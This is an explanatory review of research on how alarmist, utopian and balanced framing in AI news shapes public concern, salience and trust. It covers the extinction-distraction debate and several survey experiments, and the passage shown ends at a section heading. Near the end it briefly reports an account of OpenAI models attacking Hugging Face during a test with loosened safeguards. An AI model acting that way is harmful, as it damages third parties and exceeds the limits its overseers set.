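# How framing and extremity in public writing about AI affect attention and public understanding of AI risk

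## What framing is and how its effects are measured

Public writing about artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from predictions that AI will kill everyone to promises that it will cure every disease, though much of the writing is calmer. Researchers study which of this writing people notice and what they believe after reading it. Much of this research is about framing, which means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress. That choice affects the judgments readers are likely to form.

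Suppose a company announces an AI model that designs proteins for new medicines, and three newspapers report it. One opens with the possibility of a terrorist using the model to design a plague that ends civilisation. Another opens with the prospect of a world without cancer. The third, more cautious, reports that the model has produced some promising candidates, that no patient has taken any of them yet, and that biosecurity specialists want limits on who can use it. Every sentence in all three reports could be accurate, and their readers would still get different ideas of what had happened.

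The opening about the plague uses alarmist framing, which stresses catastrophe or extinction from AI. Utopian framing stresses very large benefits, such as the end of cancer. Balanced framing presents both risks and benefits, or both near and distant risks, along with how uncertain they are. These labels describe what an article emphasizes, so an article with alarmist framing may well be right.

Framing works partly because readers interpret a text through ideas they already have. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined 57 interviews of AI professionals with an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They define a frame as sociologists do, as a shared schema by which people interpret the world. On that account, a few words in a headline can convey a lot because they call up a story the reader already knows.

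### Extreme claims and true ones

Extremity is separate from framing. It is the distance between a claim's stated probability, severity or certainty and the middle of expert opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an older survey of machine learning researchers that gives a rough marker of that middle. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. By that marker, a writer who puts the chance at 95% makes an extreme claim, and a writer who says there is no chance makes a claim that is extreme in its certainty. As expert opinion changes, a claim that once looked extreme may look ordinary a few years later.

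An extreme claim can also be true when almost nobody in charge accepts it, so its distance from the official view doesn't show that it is wrong. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) cites the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100, which was the better estimate. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. Managers overruled them, a seal failed, and the seven crew members died.

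### The extinction statement and the *Nature* editorial

The public argument about how to write about AI risk took its present shape in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly about the technology. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

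The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction risk gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 90%, so its extremity is hard to measure. The statement compares priorities, but the headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes a bolder comparison of the sizes of the risks, placing the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The release also calls for action on harms that people already feel, and lists misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

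News outlets then framed the same 22-word statement differently. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, quoted it and added "Yikes." The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The German broadcaster DW, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), reported the statement plainly and included the organisers' stated aim of opening up discussion.

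Some academics thought the subject was getting too much attention. Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute responded to Hinton by urging readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In June, a *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", took the same side. It called narratives about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control) "fearmongering" and unconstructive. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

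Price, a philosopher, thought the editorial close to reckless. Price argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and saw no sign that *Nature* had the expertise to rule out extinction to that standard. One objection is that this rule would let anybody stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster, to which Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That seems a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't settle how prominently a newspaper should report the risk, or in what tone. The editorial's complaint also depends on a factual claim, the distraction hypothesis, that attention to existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

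### The narratives in AI news

The usual division of AI narratives comes from Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Abraham Bernstein, Steffen Staab and Anita Gohdes, who published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. According to the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from Gohdes's university, they found four:

- The existential risk narrative warns that future systems could escape human control, with results up to and including extinction. The 2023 statement belongs here.
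- The immediate harms narrative puts current problems first, such as deepfakes, AI's environmental impact and unequal access to the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter's piece is an example.
- The acceleration narrative supports building AI fast, on the ground that its benefits in solving global problems outweigh risks that its supporters think minimal.
- The balanced narrative asks for policies that deal with existential and immediate risks together. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued for this in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay in *Time* whose full title adds that people should talk about present harms too.

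Acceleration is the closest of the four to utopian framing, but it adds a recommendation to develop AI quickly, whereas a utopian essay can promise abundance and still ask developers to go slowly. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, instead sorts narratives into "strong" ones, about human-like or superintelligent machines that transform the world, and "weak" ones, about particular tools in particular settings. In eight World Health Organization documents on future technologies, Tucker found that strong narratives were rare and appeared mostly in the introductions. The four-part scheme suits the study of risk framing better because Tucker's "strong" category can include predictions of both doom and paradise.

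Well before ChatGPT, scholars were complaining that AI stories run to extremes. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The interviewees said that public conversation about AI was split between threat and magical solutions, and that stories about everyday uses lost out because they were less sensational. These were expert impressions, and the interviewers did not count stories.

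A later count found that existential risk took up a small part of the news about AI harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort the harms in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles. Societal risks, a category that includes job loss and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. The model made some sorting errors, but the gap is much too wide for them to explain. The count does not show which articles people read, and a few widely shared warnings about existential risk could reach more people than hundreds of reports on privacy.

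A negative tone in news about AI may also have little to do with AI itself. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative more often, at 40.8%. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to carry a cautionary moral, and that gap fell to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the general negativity of North American news.

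### What researchers measure

"Effect" can mean several things in this research, and writers often slide from one to another.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Whether people come across a text and pick it up | Views, clicks, sales |
| Concern | How worried people say they are when someone asks them about a risk | Survey ratings |
| Salience | How high people rank an issue among all the issues that matter to them | Rankings, or open questions about the most important problem |
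| Understanding | Whether people can say correctly what a risk is, how it would arise and how uncertain it is | Knowledge questions, written explanations |
| Action | What people do | Petitions signed, money or time given |

View counts need careful interpretation because a view is one display of a post on a screen. One person can produce many views without reading the post.

One measure in the table can rise without another rising. A person who tells a pollster that AI extinction is very worrying may still vote based on food prices, which would show high concern but low salience. Someone can also be frightened without knowing how the danger would arise. Knowledge does not always calm people. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which participants who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it.

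The best demonstration comes from climate change, where researchers have run message experiments for longer. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One exercise, meant to arouse negative emotions, raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest gain on any outcome in the study. The same exercise appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned through a dull number-checking task, where each finished page paid for a real tree. It also lowered support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it.

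The exercises that seemed to reduce tree planting were also the longest, so some participants may have run out of time. After an adjustment for length, five of the 11 exercises increased planting, but the negative-emotion exercise did not. Belief doesn't guarantee action either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that about 85% of people worldwide believe the climate is changing, and that many of them do nothing about it.

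### How to read a survey experiment

Most of the evidence on how AI framing affects readers comes from survey experiments. For example, Hoes and Gilardi ran three in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Except for a control group that read no headlines, each participant read five headlines, each with its opening text, on one of three topics: existential risks from AI, immediate risks, or benefits. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

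Random assignment matters because, outside an experiment, people who read about AI doom may already have been worried, so their worry is weak evidence that the reading affected them. It makes the groups alike on average in their politics, age and earlier fears, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the headlines. Vlasceanu and colleagues gave their control group a passage from a literary text, but Hoes and Gilardi gave theirs nothing to read, so part of any difference from that group could come from reading about AI at all. Comparing the headline groups with one another avoids this problem. Hoes and Gilardi also had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep differences in writing style from affecting the results.

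Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and methods before they collect the data. This stops them from searching the results for something striking and then presenting it as what they had expected. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, but testing so many raises the chance of false findings. Researchers usually report a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and by convention they treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. If there were no real effects, 69 independent tests would still produce three or four false findings on average, with about a 97% chance of at least one. Researchers therefore adjust P values upwards when they run many tests.

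Adjusting P values can change whether a result is statistically significant. In the third study, the existential risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The P value was 0.04 before adjustment and 0.25 after it, so the data from this scale do not settle whether the headlines had an effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.25 points with an adjusted P value of 0.01, which is solid evidence of an effect.

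A rise of 0.25 points is about 6% of the distance from the bottom of a five-point scale to the top, so the average reader shifted a little and few can have changed their minds completely. The wording of a question also affects what a study measures. The first study asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions for the two.

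Participants came from Prolific, an online panel whose members take surveys for pay. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, but they were not random samples of the American or British public. Comparisons between groups are still fairly reliable, but the average level of worry in such a sample is a much less reliable estimate of the national average.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that participants saw a handful of headlines once, chosen for them, and answered questions in the same survey. Real readers choose their own articles, see the same warning for months and watch how other people react to it. Two ideas from the study of risk suggest that this difference matters. The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people judge an event as more likely the more easily an example comes to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein,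 1999) defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which people repeat a belief because others seem to hold it or because they want approval, and each repetition makes the belief look more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein add that campaigners who deliberately start a cascade often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, but sometimes leave the public with a lasting mistaken belief. Five headlines may be enough to trigger the heuristic, but an experiment that questions strangers one at a time can't reproduce a cascade, because a cascade depends on people responding to each other.

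## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms? Three headline experiments

The distraction hypothesis can be about readers or institutions. The version about readers predicts that someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone will worry less about a hiring program that turns down women. Hoes and Gilardi tested this version. Most critics of extinction warnings care more about institutions, and expect that lawmakers, editors and funders who spend time and money on extinction will have less left for harms that people already suffer. The evidence for that version is patchier.

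### The critics' argument

Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender make the institutional claim in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that AI already causes harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and underpayment of workers, but that regulators' attention is drawn elsewhere. Companies, and academic groups that depend on industry money, publish reports that exaggerate what AI systems can do. People who fear extinction cite those reports, and regulators end up studying "imaginary scenarios". Hanna and Bender give the example of summer 2023, when AI executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks". They read that phrase as a hint at apocalypse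 that left out the harms already under way.

Some critics add that the people who issue or publish the warnings benefit from them. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggests that news outlets want clicks, and that technology leaders know fear of a distant catastrophe can distract from present harms. Jecker also points out that most people in the industry don't need to worry about a sexist algorithm refusing them a job or a loan.

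Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that the Anthropic researchers who warned of extinction in September 2026 were sincere. He objects that such warnings help the industry by making AI sound powerful enough to deserve enormous investment, and by giving conscientious companies a reason to hurry, since careless ones might otherwise build it first. Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the essay, Seymour concludes that unfounded threats misdirect both opposition and regulation. Meanwhile, employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages even where machines can't yet do the work.

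*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared just after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard argues that talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms, and that it came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. This argument doesn't depend on what the executives privately believe, which nobody can check. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch.

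The critics also disagree about what the companies want. The *Nature* editorial said that talk of doom weakens the case for regulation. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, made nearly the opposite accusation. In a post quoted in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, he said that Anthropic spreads fear to get regulation that will protect it from competitors. Both accusations could be true, since a company might want only the rules that suit it, but neither supports the other.

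The Nation gives the starkest example of a harm that a debate about extinction might leave out. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military had used an AI tool called Lavender to produce lists of people to kill in Gaza. By his account, the tool did what its operators wanted, so it falls largely outside a debate about machines that escape human control. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also complains that reporters assume the people building AI know best about its dangers, and that they ignore other critics or treat them as a token sceptical voice.

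### What five headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21, and 4,800 Americans on June 13. Nobody took part twice. All three experiments compared four groups, which saw headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, its benefits, or no headlines at all.

On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The Study 1 increase also held after adjustment. Headlines that changed no opinions would not have tested the distraction hypothesis well, so the rest of the analysis depends on these small increases.

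If the hypothesis were right about readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi used three kinds of rating. "Likelihood" asked how likely an outcome was within the next ten years, "impact" asked how significant it would be if it happened, and "capability" combined probability and severity in its wording. If the distraction effect were consistent, every estimate in this table would be negative, and most of the adjusted P values would be below 0.05.

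| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
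| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is a decrease. The increase in capability in Study 1 is the only change that remains statistically significant after adjustment, and it runs against the hypothesis. Reading about extinction may have made AI seem slightly more dangerous overall, although the increases in Study 3 were small enough to be due to chance.

In Study 2, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, about 5% of the length of the scale, as the critics would predict. The adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold for significance. Contrast may explain the fall, since misinformation may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the larger Study 3 found a slight rise. Differences in design might matter here. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British,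 and each rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas Study 3 used only Americans and had them rate every statement. Chance could also explain much of the difference in results.

The impact ratings, the only measure that ever showed a sign of distraction, are also the hardest to interpret. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, that would mean they thought a catastrophe for all of humanity about as significant as biased decisions and lost jobs. Many of them probably had something vaguer in mind. The University of Zurich's press release about the experiments is headlined *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, which fits the ratings of capability and likelihood better than the ratings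 of impact.

### How much the experiments rule out

Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, but their title makes the stronger claim that the narratives "do not distract". To support that claim, a study needs to show that it would have detected a distraction effect large enough to matter. Researchers can do this with a power analysis, which works out how small an effect a sample can reliably detect, or with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect above a chosen size. The article's main text reports neither.

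The published numbers are enough to estimate rough confidence intervals. In Study 3, ratings of the impact of immediate harms rose by 0.11 points with an unadjusted P value of 0.45, which implies a standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample) of about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4. For likelihood, it runs from about −0.2 to +0.3. Study 3 is therefore compatible with a fall of roughly 2% of the length of the scale, but fits poorly with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Five headlines probably distract a typical reader only slightly, if at all.

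That conclusion holds for the headlines in the experiments, but ChatGPT's rewriting may have removed the tone that critics object to. Watching a television presenter gasp at the odds of extinction is different from reading five sober sentences.

A newspaper that runs a story about extinction often leaves out another story, perhaps one about a wrongful arrest. The comparison closest to that choice is between people who read the existential headlines and people who read the headlines about immediate risks, but the article's main text gives no coefficient for it.

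Rating risks also doesn't require participants to choose between them. Someone can give both extinction and misinformation a 9 and still spend all their spare time on only one. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi did collect measures closer to a choice, including a ranking of outcomes and a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Study 3 dropped these, and the main text concentrates on the three ratings. In the University of Zurich release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

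Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, responded to the article by admitting to having been wrong about distraction, a position Narayanan had abandoned more than a year earlier. Narayanan distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the experiments measured, from the work of the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thought distraction had happened in neither. Campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

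### Whether extinction takes time and money from other problems

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers the most careful examination of the institutional claim, which it breaks into steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, help companies turn public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. A further premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

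Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of this. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives gained great influence over policy by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

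Risto Uuk, one of the article's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the article is not from a neutral source. Its California example is still a good one, because both kinds of bill reached the same governor and those about present harms became law. But no such example can show how many more bills on present harms legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

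The critics' strongest example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that climate summits similarly concentrate on warming and leave habitat loss to others. This division of work is sensible if others do address the remaining problems, which a summit can't guarantee.

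*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyzed reports from 18 American state committees set up to study AI. The committees gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and what they wrote about risks tended to be brief and unspecific. If anything drew attention away from biased algorithms in those reports, it was more likely the promise of economic and public benefits than fear of extinction.

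Warnings can also bring in lawmakers who were paying no attention to AI. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes the critics' case in terms of accountability, arguing that talk about what AI might decide to do displaces talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. Yet it welcomes the September 2026 scare for getting more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation, and mentions a stalled bipartisan safety bill and a flurry of action by states and cities. Only a close reading of those measures would show whether they help people whom AI is already harming.

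*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of newspaper articles about AI containing language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the release of ChatGPT. Coverage of danger evidently had room to grow, and some of the growth may have displaced coverage of subjects unrelated to danger or to AI. The paper also found that more articles mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. Such mentions are of little use to any cause, because readers can't tell from them whether to worry about deepfakes or extinction.

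Swedish opinion pages let researchers compare the two kinds of risk directly. For Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, three academics read 74 opinion pieces about AI and recorded whether risk was part of each one's main argument. They classed 11 pieces as about long-term risk, 31 as about short-term risk and 32 as neither. After ChatGPT appeared, pieces about short-term risk increased most and pieces about long-term risk increased modestly. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and neither did any computer scientist. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. The sample is small and covers one country, but if extinction had been crowding out present harms in Sweden, the numbers should have looked quite different. (One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written a piece in the sample whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI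 hides the real problems". Another coder classified it.)

The critics might reply that they meant the people who worry most about extinction, who might be expected to neglect everything else, and not Swedish newspapers. *From Paperclips to Bombs* examined posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing concern about existential risk from AI. After ChatGPT came out, discussion there shifted towards tangible risks, and most contributors wrote about the full range of dangers, so the forum did not split into rival camps. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that worries about AI might reinforce each other because extinction could come about in many ways, so anyone who takes it seriously has to think about many of the things AI might do wrong.

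Funding is easier to measure than attention, although few records are available. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, less than three months after the extinction statement, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years. The foundation also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with about $570,000 over five years in 2021. Grants can take months to approve, so the foundation may have decided on these before the statement appeared. Still, they are evidence against the idea that funders stopped supporting work on present harms as soon as extinction was in the news.

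Concern, coverage and funding can grow for both present harms and extinction risk while the remedies still compete, because a regulator with ten engineers has to decide what they will work on. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide to do. It associates the existential risk narrative with technical research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and with containing the technology worldwide. Neither would do much for someone arrested because of a faulty face match. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from a model's training data helps with present harms but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

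How to divide those engineers depends on how likely extinction is, and much of the quarrel about distraction is a disagreement about that likelihood. Work on a real danger isn't a distraction just because other dangers exist. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender called the scenarios imaginary partly because they held that language models can't reason. That premise now looks wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by thousands of AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Seymour, in Internazionale's summary, replies that the company had drawn on work by two mathematicians. OpenAI disputes that, but even if Seymour is right, the agents' proof required a great deal of reasoning.

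Seymour's better objection is that a language model has no goals of its own, and that researchers who speak of its "goals" are only describing regularities in its behavior. But a system can be dangerous without having goals of its own. In Seymour's own account of an attack by OpenAI models on another AI company, Hugging Face, the programs did what their makers had set them up to do during a test with loosened safeguards. A reader could accept that account and still worry about what a more capable program might do.

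## What readers conclude from articles that stress danger or benefit

The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments shifted opinion by a fraction of a point. An article might shift it more because it has room for examples and argument. For *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2025), Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group then answered the questions, while the other participants first read a mock news article of just over 400 words.

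Some participants read an article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and lessons tailored to each student. The rest read an article that covered the same topics but stressed what could go wrong, for example that students might never learn to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers. Most of these dangers were immediate harms, so the experiment is a better guide to the effects of ordinary bad news about AI than to the effects of extinction warnings.

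Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The changes below are relative to the control group.

| Opinion | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
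| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No significant change | −0.22 |

The article about risks had at least twice the effect of the article about benefits, and it changed some opinions that the benefits article did not. But the largest change was only 0.80 points, about 13% of the scale's range. Palm and colleagues report identical figures for the second and third opinions in the table. This may be a copying error, so at least one of those two results is less certain than it looks.

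Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, and it ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the article groups. If hasty readers have different opinions about AI, removing them from only the article groups could have created part of the difference from the control group. The comparison between the two articles is safer because the rule applied to both groups. But each side had only one article, and the one about risks may simply have been more persuasive.

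A single sentence has much less effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave some participants a sentence about AI's dangers, including the end of humanity. According to Palm and colleagues, 55% of those participants supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 58% of those who read neither.

### A packet of doomsday articles

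Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) test writing about extinction and catastrophe more fully in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of excerpts from three published articles. One group's packet, labeled "Doomsday", was about catastrophic risks and severe harm to society, and compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Of the 100 people who read it, 97 passed the reading test.

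Hou and colleagues mostly report Bayes factors instead of P values. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the reading changed opinions, divided by the probability of the same data if it didn't. (The researchers have to decide beforehand which sizes of change are plausible, and the first probability is an average over those sizes.) To use a Bayes factor, multiply it by the odds you gave to a change before you saw the data:

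odds afterwards = Bayes factor × odds beforehand

After reading the doomsday packet, people had less confidence that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 36.87 for a change. That evidence should move someone from even odds to a probability of about 97% that the change is real, and a sceptic from 10 to 1 against to nearly 4 to 1 in favor. Readers also rated AI's overall impact on society as worse, with a Bayes factor of 147,324, which should persuade almost anyone that the ratings changed. The change isn't necessarily large, because a Bayes factor also grows with the number of readers and with how consistently they move. Hou and colleagues report the size of the change in an appendix.

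Unlike P values, Bayes factors can also support the absence of a change. The data were 7.01 times as probable if the packet had no effect on a combined measure of whether AI will match or replace human workers. They also favored no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users (4.83) and developers (3.27) for harm caused by AI. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive. This is surprising because many doomsday articles are about losing control of AI, but 97 readers may have been too few to settle the question.

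A larger problem is that Hou and colleagues compared the doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The question about society was the same both times, so the drop in those ratings is fairly convincing. But the questions about safety testing and loss of control were different after the reading, and the later ones may have drawn gloomier answers whatever people had read. Another 718 participants read neutral packets and were surveyed before and after in the same way. Comparing the two groups' changes would have largely removed the problem.

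The main experiment tested how those 718 people responded to language that makes AI sound human. One packet, for instance, said that nobody fully understands how large AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the edited version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little difference, although critics often blame humanlike language for misleading the public. When Hou and colleagues combined their packets on language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favored no difference between the two styles on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the last. They acknowledge that such wording could still affect people over years of reading.

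The study also counted humanlike phrases in participants' own short descriptions of a chatbot conversation. The doomsday readers used more such phrases after reading, but the evidence for a real increase is weak. The Bayes factor was 2.671, and on the usual scale a factor below 3 is weak, one from 3 to 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. The paper calls this evidence "strong", though its next paragraph calls a factor of 2.893 "weak". For someone who starts with even odds, a factor of 2.671 gives a 73% probability of a real increase and a 27% probability of none.

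### Progress, risk and trust in Germany

Wording mattered more in a German study that measured trust, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026). In August 2025, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger had 862 people read a short news article about research in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. Some versions of the article stressed progress and others stressed risk. Some versions also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, others described it as precise and objective, and the rest did neither.

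In an experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, people read an article about a chatbot that framed AI as either progress or a risk. When the article described the chatbot as neither warm nor precise, readers of the progress version trusted AI 0.43 points more, on a seven-point scale, than readers of the risk version. The difference nearly disappeared when the article described the chatbot as precise (−0.05) or warm (0.03), and it averaged about 0.14 points across the three descriptions. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that progress framing increased trust in AI. The researchers suggest that a reassuring description helps people who have just read about risks and is redundant for people who have just read about progress. Every article used one of the two framings, so the experiment can't show whether the progress framing raised trust or the risk framing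 lowered it.

Some participants were probably paying little attention. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed 73.5% of the sample, so they relaxed it to five or more blocks before they analyzed any data. Careless answers usually make effects harder to detect, so the true effect on attentive readers may be larger.

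In the other experiment, 868 people read a progress or risk article about AI and labor shortages, then chatted with a bot about a different subject, brain–computer interfaces. The article's framing had no detectable direct effect on trust in the bot. The risk article made people more afraid, and fearful people trusted the bot less, but this indirect effect lowered trust by only about 0.05 points. In the first experiment, fear didn't explain the effect of framing at all.

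Participants' trust was more closely related to their existing attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it than to what they read. Silva Luna and colleagues combined these three factors into a single score. In the first experiment, each extra point on that score was associated with 0.76 more points of trust. That isn't evidence that knowledge produces trust, because the score partly measures whether people already liked AI.

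### Opinions close to the text move most

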